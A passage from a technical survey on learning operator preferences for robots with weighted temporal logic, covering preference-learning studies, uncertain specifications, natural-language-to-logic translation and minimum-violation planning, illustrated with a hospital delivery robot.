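The weighted version of robustness that Karagulle and colleagues use for learning multiplies each score by a positive weight before taking the minimum or maximum:

- "*A* and *B*" scores min(w₁r_A, w₂r_B), and "*A* or *B*" scores max(w₁r_A, w₂r_B).
- "Always *A*" scores the smallest value of wₜr_A(t) over all steps *t*, and "eventually *A*" scores the largest.
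- "Not" reverses the sign, as before.

If every weight is 1, the result is ordinary robustness.

In the worked example, two signals *x* and *y* must satisfy *x* ≤ 0 and *y* ≥ 0 at the same step at least once. Inside the "and", the condition on *x* has weight 1 and the condition on *y* has weight 2. Each step also has its own weight.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 1 | −1 | −2 | −2 |
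| *y* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Unweighted: smaller of −*x* and *y* | −1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Weighted: smaller of −*x* and 2*y* | −1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Weight of the step | 1.5 | 0.3 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Product of the last two rows | −1.5 | 0.3 | 6 | 2.4 |

The score for "eventually" is the largest entry, so the weights raise it from 2 to 6. The largest entry is now at step 2 instead of step 3. But the entry at step 0, where the signals violate the condition, stays negative.

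This holds for every formula. The simplest parts, such as *y* ≥ 0, have no weights, so their scores are unchanged. Multiplying a score by a positive number keeps its sign. The smallest of several numbers is positive exactly when all of them are positive, and negative exactly when at least one is negative, so its sign depends only on their signs. The same goes for the largest. Working up from the simplest parts to the whole formula, the weighted score therefore always has the same sign as the unweighted one. For any positive weights,

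score of a rule-breaking run < 0 < score of a rule-abiding run

The operator's answers can change only the weights, so they cannot make a rule-breaking run rank highest. If she prefers a rolling stop to a full one, no choice of weights reproduces that preference, and a learner that looks for the weights matching the most answers will get that one wrong.

Weights cannot change a score of exactly zero, so it needs separate treatment. A car can obey the rule "the speed is 0" only by scoring zero on it, so every car that stops properly would tie. Karagulle and colleagues replace such a condition with a true-or-false signal that scores plus or minus infinity, which removes it from the comparison of rule-abiding runs. The hospital robot's propositions *d* and *s* are all true-or-false, so every run that satisfies φ would score infinity and the weights could not rank them. For the weights to have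 any effect, the engineer has to rewrite the rules in measured quantities, such as the distance to the stairwell door, and give the docking rule a time limit so that it applies to a finite run.

### How to read a weight

A larger weight can make a part of the specification matter less. Suppose one run clears the dock condition by 0.3 metres and the door condition by 0.6, and another has these margins reversed. Without weights, both score 0.3, the smaller margin. With a weight of 2 on the door condition, the first run scores min(0.3, 1.2) = 0.3 and the second scores min(0.6, 0.6) = 0.6. Doubling the door's weight favours the run that passes closer to the door, because a larger weight makes a condition's weighted margin less likely to be the smallest.

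Mehdipour and colleagues avoid this with a slightly different formula. They scale the weights in an "and" to add up to 1, then multiply a satisfied part's margin by one minus its weight and a violated part's margin by its weight. In their example, the weights are 2/3 and 1/3. If both parts hold with a margin of 0.25, the scores are 0.083 and 0.167. If both fail by 0.25, the scores are −0.167 and −0.083. The more important part has the lower score in both cases, so it decides the result.

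Weights can also rank runs that all break the specification. In another example, a car must reach a green area within seven steps, stay in its lane and avoid a blocked stretch of road, but it cannot do all three. One path crosses the blocked stretch and another leaves the lane for the same length of time. When avoiding the blocked stretch has the larger weight, the path that leaves the lane gets the higher score.

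### Searching for the weights

Few operators could state such weights themselves, so Karagulle and colleagues infer them from comparisons. For each pair of runs in which the operator preferred *s*⁺ to *s*⁻, they look for weights *w* with

r(*s*⁺, *w*) > r(*s*⁻, *w*)

Multiplying the outermost weights by the same positive number multiplies every score by that number, so the rankings don't change. The learner can therefore search only weights between 0 and 1. In the worked example, it could replace the inner weights 1 and 2 with 0.5 and 1, and the step weights with 0.5, 0.1, 1 and 0.4. This lowers the score from 6 to 1 but keeps any two runs in the same order. If no weights fit all the answers, the learner looks for weights that fit as many as possible.

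Their simplest method draws 1,000 random sets of weights and keeps the best. They also tried gradient descent, with smooth approximations of the minimum, the maximum and the count of correct pairs. This was much slower, and smoothing the minimum and maximum too much can break the guarantee about signs.

Neither method can establish that no better weights exist. Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, turn the search into a mixed-integer linear program, a type of optimisation problem for which solvers can prove that a solution is the best. The obstacle is that weights multiply each other where operators are nested. At step 2 of the example, the score of *y* is multiplied by 2 and then by 3. They remove these products in two steps:

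1. **Pruning.** If a run satisfies the formula, any part with a negative or zero score cannot decide the total, whatever its weight. In the example, the program deletes step 0.
2. **Logarithms.** All the remaining scores are positive, so the program can replace them with their logarithms. Products become sums, and because the logarithm always increases, the largest and smallest entries stay where they were.

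If u₁ and u₂ are the inner weights and w₂ is the weight of step 2, that step's score becomes

log w₂ + min(log u₁ + log 2, log u₂ + log 1)

The unknowns are now the logarithms of the weights, and the program only adds them. Integer variables record which entry sets each minimum or maximum. For a run that breaks the formula, the program keeps only the negative parts, takes their absolute values, and swaps minimum and maximum.

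### The driving study

Karagulle and colleagues tested sampling and gradient descent with eight people aged 25 to 35, six of them men. In one scenario, a car approached a stop sign, and in the other, a pedestrian was on a crossing. For each scenario, the researchers simulated 100 runs that obeyed the rules and arranged them in 50 pairs that were different enough to tell apart. Each participant chose the better run in every pair. The models learned from 35 of a person's answers and predicted the other 15, and the researchers repeated this with ten random splits.

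The two baselines were the Bradley-Terry model and a support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier. Both used features of the run's motion and its unweighted robustness. The table gives the share of held-out answers that each method predicted correctly.

| Method | Stop sign | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, random sampling | 77.0% | 91.4% |
| Weights, gradient descent | 72.4% | too slow to finish |
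| Bradley-Terry | 75.7% | 88.4% |
| SVM | 76.7% | 88.7% |

The weights predicted preferences about as well as the baselines at the stop sign and slightly better at the crossing, where their advantage over the SVM was 2.7 percentage points, or between one and two of each person's fifty answers.

For the safety test, the researchers used models fitted to a single participant and paired rule-abiding runs with simulated rule-breaking ones at the stop sign. After training on rule-abiding runs only, Bradley-Terry preferred the rule-abiding run in 40% of the pairs and the SVM in 31%, both below the 50% expected by chance. With 50 mixed pairs added to the training data, Bradley-Terry reached 87% and the SVM 100%. The weighted formula scored 100% both times because any choice of weights would have given that result.

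The baselines' failure shows the risk of learning only from examples that obey the traffic rule. But a program that checks the rule before using the baseline would also have scored 100%. The test therefore shows that a learned preference needs to be used with a rule, but it doesn't show that the two have to be in the same formula.

Results from eight people show that the procedure runs on real answers and that one formula with different weights can fit several people fairly well, but they don't establish how many drivers the method would suit. Even if it had worked for all eight, it could still fail for up to 31% of similar drivers, at 95% confidence. The sample is also too small to separate methods this close in accuracy. If two methods were equally good, one or the other would still come out ahead for at least seven of the eight people about 7% of the time.

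Repeating the split ten times doesn't help with this, because it reuses the same fifty answers. The study also lacked a single model fitted to everyone's answers, so it cannot show how much of the accuracy came from personalisation. Nobody rode in a car that used the learned weights.

### Choosing the questions

*Incorporating Logic in Online Preference Learning for Safe Personalization of Autonomous Vehicles* (Karagulle, Ozay and colleagues, 2024) presents an online version that needs fewer comparisons because it chooses each question based on earlier answers. It starts with a random sample of weight sets, all equally likely. At each step, it asks the question that should narrow down the candidates most, then updates their probabilities. It stops when one candidate reaches 99% or after twelve questions.

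Suppose two equally likely candidates are left. One scores run A higher than run B by 1, and the other scores B higher by 1. If the operator chooses A, the Bradley-Terry model multiplies the odds in favour of the first candidate by e, or about 2.7. After five such answers on different pairs, the first candidate's probability is 99.3%, and the questions stop.

In simulations where the true weights were among the candidates, the method needed a median of 10 questions in both the pedestrian and overtaking scenarios, compared with about 25 when it chose questions at random. When the true weights were not among the candidates, the best candidate still agreed with them on 88% of all possible questions in the pedestrian scenario and 83% in the overtaking scenario.

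Eleven people then used a driving simulator, with runs produced by professional racing drivers. The researchers discarded one person's overtaking data, which left 21 cases. After the training questions, each participant compared the run that the learned weights ranked highest with the lowest-ranked run, the middle one and one picked at random. The weights agreed with 94% of the training answers and 79% of the new ones. Agreement with the new answers rose to 86% in the cases where the method had reached 99% confidence. In three of the four cases where it had not, the weights predicted at most one of the three new answers, so low confidence was a useful sign that the weights might be wrong.

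The result is encouraging for so few questions, but the top-ranked run should be easy to tell from the bottom one, and a guess would be right half the time. The theoretical guarantee is weaker than the results. Under the human study's settings, it ensures that the chosen weights agree with the best-fitting candidate on at least 56% of the questions asked, or at least seven out of twelve.

### A simulated robot and a motor race

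Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay tried their mixed-integer program on two other problems. In a simulation, a robot had to visit area A or B within ten seconds and area C within the next ten, while avoiding an unsafe square and staying inside the boundary. The researchers made up preferences for five pairs of runs instead of collecting them from people, then reversed one, and then reversed all five. Each version led to different weights and a different path, which shows that the path responds to small changes in the preferences.

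The other problem was to rank Formula 1 cars at Monza, using the finishing order in place of an operator's preferences. The temporal-logic formula had five clauses, covering laps completed, starting position, the gap to the car ahead, lap times and pit stops. The program learned from the 2021, 2022 and 2024 races and then ranked the cars in the 2025 race. The table gives the percentage of pairs of cars ranked in the right order.

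| Method | Finishers only: training | Finishers only: 2025 | All cars: training | All cars: 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 86.7 | 82.5 | 81.2 | 78.8 |
| Mixed-integer program | 92.9 | 81.7 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| Random sampling, no lap-time clause | 86.7 | 82.5 | 81.3 | 78.9 |
| Mixed-integer program, no lap-time clause | 93.9 | 81.7 | 90.2 | 64.7 |

The program always fitted the training races better than sampling did, but it beat sampling on the new race in only one of four comparisons. In that comparison, its 6.5-point gain was smaller than the spread of about 10 points between repetitions of the sampling method. Without the lap-time clause and with all cars included, the program did much worse on the new race, which Karagulle and colleagues attribute to overfitting. They also stopped the solver after four hours, so its weights may not have been optimal even for the training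 data.

Some of the remaining error comes from the structure of the formula. Among cars that complete every lap, the finishing order depends on the sum of their lap times. A formula built from minimums and maximums can't compute that sum. It scores a whole race by its single most critical value, so it can't account for a car being slightly slower on every lap.

The same limit affects the hospital robot, because an operator who gives a reward of 24 per handover wants the robot to count handovers. Mehdipour and colleagues also define a version based on weighted averages, in which visiting a region three times can score higher than visiting it once. This version keeps the guarantee about signs, but the learning methods described here use the one with minimums and maximums.

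### Which rankings the weights can produce

All these experiments assume that some set of weights can express the ranking a person has in mind. Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues (2026), in *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank*, examine that assumption. They start with the formula "*x* ≥ 0 and *y* ≥ 0" and four runs. In the hospital, *x* could be the robot's margin from the stairwell door and *y* its margin from the patients' beds:

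| Run | *x* | *y* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1/8 |
| 2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 8 |

Each run scores min(w₁*x*, w₂*y*), so only the ratio w₂/w₁ affects the ranking. Going through its possible values gives every ranking without ties:

| w₂/w₁ | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Above 16 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 4 to 16 | 2, 1, 3, 4 |
| 1 to 4 | 2, 3, 1, 4 |
| 1/4 to 1 | 3, 2, 4, 1 |
| 1/16 to 1/4 | 3, 4, 2, 1 |
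| Below 1/16 | 4, 3, 2, 1 |

That makes six of the 24 conceivable rankings. The paper lists seven, but two (3, 2, 1, 4 and 2, 3, 4, 1) cannot occur, and the list leaves out 3, 2, 4, 1. In all six, the score rises to a peak somewhere along the sequence from run 1 to run 4 and then falls. No weights can therefore represent an operator who wants the robot to keep well clear of either the door or the beds and dislikes compromises between them, because she would rank runs 1 and 4 above 2 and 3.

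The engineer can fix this by writing the same formula twice, joined by "or". The rule is logically unchanged, but each copy now has its own weights, and the score becomes the larger of two minimums. With suitable weights, the score of each of the four runs depends on a different weight, so all 24 rankings are possible. Joining the two copies with "and" adds just as many weights but allows no new rankings. The way an engineer writes a rule can therefore determine which operators' preferences the robot can learn.

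Karagulle and colleagues call a formula rank-realizable for a set of runs if its weights can produce every ranking of them. They call the size of the largest such set the formula's rank-capacity. For the rule "at every step, *x* ≥ 0 or *y* ≥ 0" over a short horizon, their program found a rank-capacity of at least 6. Joining two copies of the rule with "or" raised this lower bound to 12, and joining four raised it to 24.

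For the robot task with areas A, B and C, the capacity was at least 45, the largest number the program could handle within an hour. This means that the formula can rank some set of 45 signals in any order, but a real robot may be unable to produce those signals. When the authors took twelve actual paths for the task, the program could not confirm that every ranking was possible. Every ranking may still be possible, because the test is sufficient but not necessary. The authors attribute the result to several of the paths being nearly the same.

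### Preferences the formula does not mention

Adding weights cannot capture a preference about something the formula leaves out. The score depends only on the quantities in the formula, so two runs with the same values for these quantities get the same score under any weights. Suppose the hospital robot has a warning beeper that it can switch off, and the formula includes only the distances to the dock and the stairwell door. A silent trip and a beeping trip along the same path always get the same score, though the operator who wants quiet strongly prefers the silent one.

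The gap can be hard to notice when something in the formula happens to correlate with what she cares about. The ward corridor passes the stairwell door and the service corridor does not, so weights that favour distance from the door could match all her answers about the two routes. If the hospital then moved the patients to the service corridor, the robot would keep using it and wake them. The engineer could not foresee this from high accuracy on comparisons from the old layout.

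Even for quantities in the formula, the weights cannot express a preference for smaller margins. Minimums, maximums and multiplication by a positive number never turn a larger margin into a lower score, so a run whose margins are at least as large as another's in every condition at every step scores at least as high under any weights. The overtaking formula in the online driving study requires distances and relative speed to stay above certain limits. If two overtakes have the same speed and one keeps larger distances throughout, no weights can represent a passenger who prefers the closer one. To represent that preference, the engineer would have to add a condition that is harder to meet at larger distances.

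Karagulle and colleagues partly deal with missing preferences by adding clauses that every reasonable run satisfies. For the pedestrian scenario, they required acceleration to stay below 10 and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, below 30, so that there would be more clauses to weight. An engineer could do the same in the hospital by adding "the noise is always below 130 decibels". A trip at 60 decibels satisfies this clause by a margin of 70, and one at 40 decibels by a margin of 90. With a weight of 0.005, the clause scores 0.35 for the first trip and 0.45 for the second. If both trips keep a margin of 0.6 from the door, the noise clause has the smallest score in each, so the quieter trip is ranked higher.

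This works only if the engineer thinks of noise beforehand, just as they must list the features for an ordinary learned reward in advance. The new clause is also part of the specification, so if an alarm on the robot reached 131 decibels, the run would get a negative score and rank below every run that follows the rules, as if the robot had entered the stairwell.

### Compared with a free reward inside the allowed actions

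Alternatively, the operator's reward can take any form if we enforce the rules separately by restricting the robot to allowed actions, as Wen and colleagues do. The reward can then account for the beeper, as long as the robot's state records whether the beeper is on. It can also count handovers and favour smaller margins.

The restricted game also gives a stronger guarantee when chance is involved, because every possible run in it obeys the rule. Weighted scores rank individual runs correctly, but a policy produces many possible runs, and averaging their scores can hide the bad ones, as it can with unweighted robustness. The weights also rank only the runs that someone proposes, so a separate controller still has to find a good run, and the robot has to keep to the specification during the search.

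In return, the weighted formula offers a small, structured set of possible preferences. The online study needed at most twelve questions per person and scenario, whereas learning a separate reward for every state and action on Wen and colleagues' largest grid would take up to 49,500 ratings. Most of this difference comes from assuming that only a few quantities matter, and the same assumption can be built into a free reward. In the first driving study, a Bradley-Terry model with a handful of features, fitted to the same 35 answers, predicted almost as well as the weighted formula. None of these studies directly compares a weighted formula with a free reward learned within a set of allowed actions.

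The weights have a clearer advantage when the robot cannot obey every rule. If the robot has no winning strategy in the game, the set of allowed actions gives no guidance, but a weighted formula still ranks the possible violations. An engineer can also use the formula without a finite model of the environment, provided they can simulate runs and measure their margins.

An engineer who has a model could use both methods. A program would compute the allowed actions from the rules. The learner would fit a reward whose features include the weighted score, the number of handovers and whether the beeper is on. It would estimate the score's weights and the other coefficients together from the operator's answers, which would probably take more than twelve questions.

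## When the specification itself is uncertain or incomplete

Pruned games, shields and weighted formulas all enforce the engineer's formula, as judged by labels from the robot's sensors. But the formula may leave out something the hospital cares about, or the labels may be wrong. In either case the proof is still correct, but it no longer guarantees that people are protected as intended.

### A rule that nobody wrote down

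Suppose the hospital also has an isolation room with a door at each end. The robot can drive straight through it from the dock to the nurses' station in two steps, one into the room and one out. All the staff know to keep out, so nobody mentioned the room to the engineer, and φ covers only the stairwell and the dock. A round trip through the room takes four steps and earns 6 per step for either operator. The ward corridor earns 4 per step for the operator who wants speed, and the service corridor earns 3 per step for the operator who wants quiet.

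A learner that maximises either operator's reward will therefore drive through the isolation room on every trip. Wen and colleagues' method does not prevent this, because a maximally permissive strategy contains every strategy that satisfies φ, including those that exploit a gap in φ. A learner that stopped searching once it found a decent route might never have entered the room.

The operator's reward can close the gap in the specification only after the robot has used it, because neither operator will lower the reward for entering the room until she notices that the robot has been going there.

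### Wrong labels

Now suppose the formula is complete, but the robot's map labels the stairwell landing as part of the service corridor. When the robot crosses the landing, the automaton stays in *away*, and a monitor that uses the same labels reports no violation. The stairwell route earns 6 per step, so the robot takes it every time. A permanent label error on a high-reward route causes constant violations, because the learner searches for high-reward routes that the automaton allows.

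Random errors are less serious at first. But if a sensor occasionally misses the stairwell door and lets the robot onto the stairs, the robot is certain to violate the specification during an endless run, even though the proof puts the probability of a violation at zero.

False alarms can also do harm. A single false "stairwell" label sends the automaton to *failed*, which it never leaves. No policy can satisfy φ from there, so all policies rank equally on the first goal and only the operator's reward distinguishes them. A robot that followed the two-step objective literally would then start using the real stairwell. The engineer can avoid this by returning the automaton to *away* after each alarm and having the robot minimise the number of alarms.

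### Planning with several candidate formulas

An engineer who is unsure of the rules can keep several versions of them. Shah, Li and Shah (2019), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, replace the single formula with a probability distribution over a finite list of formulas. A run scores +1 for each formula it satisfies and −1 for each one it violates. They define four ways of combining these scores:

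- **Most likely:** count only the formula with the highest probability.
- **Maximum coverage:** add up the scores for all the formulas.
- **Minimum regret:** multiply each score by the formula's probability, then add them up.
- **Chance constrained:** do the same, but keep only the most probable formulas, stopping once their probabilities add up to at least 1 − δ.

If *p* is the probability that the run satisfies the true formula, the minimum-regret score is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1. Minimising regret therefore maximises the chance of obeying the hospital's actual rule.

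Suppose the engineer has two candidate specifications, both of which include φ. Candidate A has probability 0.7 and adds that the robot must keep visiting the nurses' station. Candidate B has probability 0.3 and adds that the robot must never enter the ward corridor.

| Routine | Satisfies | Most likely | Coverage | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver through the stairwell | neither | −1 | −2 | −1 |
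| Stay parked on the dock | B | −1 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Deliver along the ward corridor | A | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Deliver along the service corridor | A and B | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The coverage and regret criteria both rank the service corridor higher. The most-likely criterion ranks the two corridors equally. If the operator's reward then breaks the tie, an operator who wants speed will have the robot take the ward corridor, where it has a 30% chance of breaking a real rule.

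If a broken lift closes the service corridor, no remaining routine satisfies both candidate formulas. Using the ward corridor is now better than staying parked under the regret criterion, but the two are equal under the coverage criterion because each satisfies one formula.

With three candidate formulas, coverage and regret can favor opposite actions. In one of the paper's examples, two formulas with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.15 forbid visiting a certain place, and a third with a probability of 0.8 requires it. Coverage favors avoiding the place because more formulas forbid the visit than require it. Coverage therefore depends on how the engineer writes the list, since splitting one formula into two similar versions makes it count twice. Shah, Li and Shah recommend coverage when each formula comes from a different expert, and regret when a program has inferred the formulas from demonstrations.

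None of the four criteria depends on how bad a violation would be. A 5% chance that the isolation room is off limits has very little effect on the regret score, and a chance constraint with δ = 0.1 may let the robot ignore the rule. When the possible harm is serious, the engineer can require the robot to satisfy every candidate, if some routine satisfies them all. In the table, this reduces the reward by 1 per step for the operator who wants speed.

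### Setting a dinner table

Shah, Li and Shah tested the criteria on a robot arm that had to place eight objects on a table. The dinner plate, small plate and bowl had to be stacked in that order, which left 6,720 valid orders for the eight objects. An earlier program had used 30 human demonstrations to infer a distribution over 25 formulas, in which the true formula ranked fourth.

| Criterion | Formulas used | Robot runs with a violation (of 20) | Simulated runs with a violation (of 20,000) | Different orders in simulation |
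|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum regret | 25 | 0 | 3 | 1,962 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 0 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Most likely | 1 | 8 | 10,080 | 10,215 |

The most likely formula lacked one of the true ordering rules. The robot broke that rule in half the simulated runs, about the rate expected if it chose at random which of two objects to place first. With δ = 0.3, the list was too short to include the true formula, but violations were rare, presumably because its three formulas together contained the missing rule.

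The safer criteria also produced less variety in the orders the trained robots used. This matters for an operator with her own preferences, because the robot can please her only by choosing among the orders it still considers acceptable. However, the table shows only the orders the robots used, and the formulas may have permitted more. The experiment also did not include an operator's reward.

Enforcing more formulas also takes more computation. The automaton for the single most likely formula had 193 states, and the one for all 25 had 3,025. In the worst case, the number of states grows exponentially with the number of formulas. The method excludes rules such as G F *d* because each formula must combine a safety part with a part that a finite run can complete. The engineer would instead have to write something like "return to the dock before the end of the shift".

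The method assumes the labels are correct, and it can't account for a rule that is missing from every candidate. If nobody thought of the isolation room, its rule has probability zero under all four criteria.

### Learning which goals a person prefers

A program can learn how a person ranks outcomes instead of estimating which formula is the true one. Rahmani and Fu (2025), in *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons*, represent such a ranking as a finite automaton in which every state has a rank. The automaton reads a finite sequence of events, and the rank of the state it ends in shows how good the sequence is.

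In one example, a robot bee pollinates tulips, daisies and orchids. Its supervisor most wants it to pollinate the tulips first and then at least one other kind. She least wants it to pollinate nothing, only daisies or only orchids. She ranks two other outcomes between these but cannot compare them with each other. In one, the bee pollinates only tulips. In the other, it pollinates two kinds, starting with daisies or orchids. A numerical reward could not represent these preferences, because any two numbers are either equal or in a definite order.

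For each pair of sequences, the person says that one is better, that they are equally good, or that she cannot compare them. The program then works as follows:

1. It groups sequences that she called equally good, directly or through a chain of answers, and gives each group a rank.
2. It builds a tree with a state for every beginning of every sequence.
3. It merges states of the tree one pair at a time, and rejects any merger that would give one state two different ranks.

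Rahmani and Fu prove that deciding whether an automaton of a given size fits a set of answers is NP-complete, so no efficient method exists for all cases unless P = NP. Their program is fast, and it provably finds the smallest correct automaton if the answers are "characteristic". This roughly means that the sequences must use every transition and distinguish every pair of states, and that the answers must determine how any two sequences in the sample compare. An engineer can't check this without knowing the true automaton.

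In the experiments, a program generated random sequences and answered according to the bee supervisor's true ranking. The table shows how many of ten attempts recovered that ranking exactly.

| Sequences in the sample | Each compared with a third of the others | Each compared with half of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 3 | 3 |
| 200 | 6 | 9 |
| 400 | 4 | 10 |
| 700 | 9 | 10 |

For a task with three events, comparing each of 200 sequences with half the others takes at least 10,000 comparisons. At ten seconds each, a person would need about 28 hours. Rahmani and Fu leave the choice of more informative questions to future work.

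The simulated supervisor also never made a mistake. A real one might mistakenly call a good and a bad sequence equally good, and the first step would then merge their groups. The method doesn't stop a learned ranking from putting a rule-breaking run at the top, so the engineer would still have to enforce φ separately.

### Inferring a formula from demonstrations

A program can also infer the rule itself from behaviour. *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) describes a search for a short formula that the demonstrations satisfy much better than random behaviour does. The comparison is necessary because a formula that is always true would fit any demonstration.

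The violation cost of a run measures how badly it violates a formula. It is the fewest time steps that would have to be skipped for the rest of the run to satisfy the formula, with later steps discounted. If the robot is in the stairwell at steps 2 and 5 and γ is 0.9, the violation cost of G ¬*s* is 0.9² + 0.9⁵, or 1.40. A run with one lapse therefore fits the formula much better than a run with twenty, although both violate it.

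Demonstrations often fit several formulas, just as they fit several rewards. If a person always sets out the plates before the cutlery, the order may be a rule or a coincidence. If she chose the order at random, she would put the plates first in all five of five demonstrations only 3% of the time. But she may also do it out of habit, which would produce the same evidence as a rule. In the dinner-table experiment, even 30 demonstrations left three wrong formulas ranked above the right one.

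### Translating from ordinary language

The other main source of formulas, according to the survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026), is explicit input, which increasingly means a language model's translation of an ordinary sentence. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* reports how often the resulting formula was logically equivalent to the intended one:

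| Translator | Robot instructions | Formula patterns absent from the training data | Commands for a mine rover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0% | 74.0% | 97.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.5% | 73.3% | 96.2% |
| Small classifier that runs on the robot | 80.0% | 66.3% | 95.4% |

The researchers ran each of the two large models only once. They trained the classifier on data for each task. It chooses answers to questions about the sentence from a fixed set, instead of writing the formula itself.

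Even the highest of these figures is low for a safety rule. If a hospital has ten rules and the translator has an independent 97.2% chance of getting each one right, the chance that all ten are right is 75%. At 91% per rule, it is 39%.

*End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five language models translate 5,900 sentences into linear temporal logic. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, translated 69% correctly, and accuracy fell as the formulas grew more complex. When the sentences referred to coloured regions on a robot's map instead of abstract symbols, it translated 48% correctly.

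The software then tried to compute a controller for each correctly translated rule it could handle. It succeeded for 97% of these rules, and every controller satisfied its formula. Computing controllers was therefore far more reliable than translating the rules into formulas.

Checking that a formula is well formed catches few of these errors. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) presents a translator whose output was well formed 93.7% of the time but had the intended meaning only 27.8% of the time. In *RESTL*, Fang, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained a translator for signal temporal logic. Its output matched the reference formula in 68% of cases on one dataset and 60% on another. They required an exact match, so some of the rejected formulas may have been equivalent to the reference.

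The errors they show in an earlier model would matter on a real robot. In one, "remains below 0.3" became "is below 0.3 at some point". In another, a rule about braking for obstacles in reverse gear lost the gear condition. A similar error in the hospital's docking rule could turn G F *d* into F G *d*, and the robot would eventually have to stop delivering for good, whatever its operator wanted.

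Translation can also omit rules. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) tested models on the requirement that only the person who starts a call may talk and the others may only listen. The models often produced a formula that covered the speaker or the listeners, but not both.

Sometimes the problem is in the natural-language sentence itself. Bayat and colleagues had to rewrite 29% of the paraphrases in their test, which raised the models' average accuracy by about ten percentage points. *LTLGuard* (2026) found a requirement in a standard test set that made no sense even when read alongside its reference formula.

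Bayat and colleagues' system translates each formula back into English by fixed rules and asks the user to confirm it before computing a controller. This should help users catch wrong operators, though they have not yet measured how often users notice a mistake. It is less likely to help with the isolation room, because the translation would contain only rules that someone had already stated.

### When the rules conflict

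A longer list of rules is also more likely to contain a conflict. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) gives the example of a car that is behind a broken-down vehicle and cannot make progress without leaving its lane.

When no strategy satisfies every rule, minimum-violation planning looks for the least bad one. *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (2013) describes the aim as satisfying the most important parts of the specification. *What to Do When You Can't Do It All* (2020) divides the specification into hard rules and soft ones.

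Suppose the service corridor is closed and the robot has an urgent load. In order of importance, it must keep out of the stairwell, make the delivery and keep out of the ward corridor.

| Option | Steps in the stairwell | Missed deliveries | Steps in the ward corridor | Simple total | Ranked total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stairwell | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 256 |
| Stay parked | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 16 |
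| Ward corridor | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Simply counting violations makes the ward corridor the worst choice, but it is the best under the ranked total, which multiplies the first count by 256 and the second by 16. If no count can exceed 15, one violation of a more important rule outweighs all possible violations of the less important ones. The 2026 planner uses the same idea, rounding each violation to a whole number and giving each rule its own block of binary digits so an ordinary optimiser can handle the ranking as a single number.

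An engineer could put the operator's reward in the lowest block, where rounding and capping would keep it below every rule even though its scale is unknown. But the ranking is reliable only when outcomes are certain. A route with a 0.5% chance of one step in the stairwell has an expected ranked total of 1.28, which is better than the 2 for the ward corridor. When outcomes are uncertain, the top rule needs an even larger penalty, and to set it the engineer again needs to know how small the risks can be.

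### How much belongs in the formula

Researchers disagree about how much of what people want should go into the formula. Kasenberg and Scheutz favour formulas, and repeat the criticisms that learned rewards are hard for people to understand and correct, and that such rewards cannot represent some moral and social goals that depend on the order of events. The second criticism applies only to rewards based on the current state, because a reward machine can remember earlier events. The first is more convincing, because an engineer can read G ¬*w* and object to it, which is hard to do with a table of 49,500 learned numbers.

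Shah, Li and Shah point out that writing a correct and complete formula is difficult, and that experts may contradict one another. Wen and colleagues rely on the reward to cover any preferences that nobody considered at design time. A mistake in the formula can also do more harm than a mistake in the reward. Because the formula ranks strictly above the reward, a wrong rule overrides any amount of reward, whereas an operator can correct a wrong reward with more feedback.

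The ward corridor shows what is at stake. The table gives the highest average reward per step for three ways of treating it.

| Treatment of the ward corridor | Operator who wants speed, service corridor open | Operator who wants speed, service corridor closed | Operator who wants quiet, service corridor open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left to the operator's reward | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Forbidden by a hard rule | 3 | 0 | 3 |
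| Forbidden by a soft rule, ranked below deliveries | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The hard rule guarantees the patients quiet from the first day, even while the robot is still learning. Without it, an operator who wants quiet has to let the robot disturb them before her ratings can teach it to stay away. For an operator who wants speed, the rule makes the robot slower, especially when the lift breaks.

A hard rule is therefore most justified when a single violation does lasting harm and no reasonable operator would want one, as with the stairwell. It is less justified for noise in a corridor, because operators disagree about it and nobody is injured while the robot learns.

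The soft rule takes a decision away from the operator, even though it looks like a good compromise in the table. If she subtracts 10 for each step in the ward corridor, she would rather have no deliveries while the service corridor is closed than have the robot use the ward corridor. But the ranking puts deliveries first, so the robot keeps driving past the patients' rooms.
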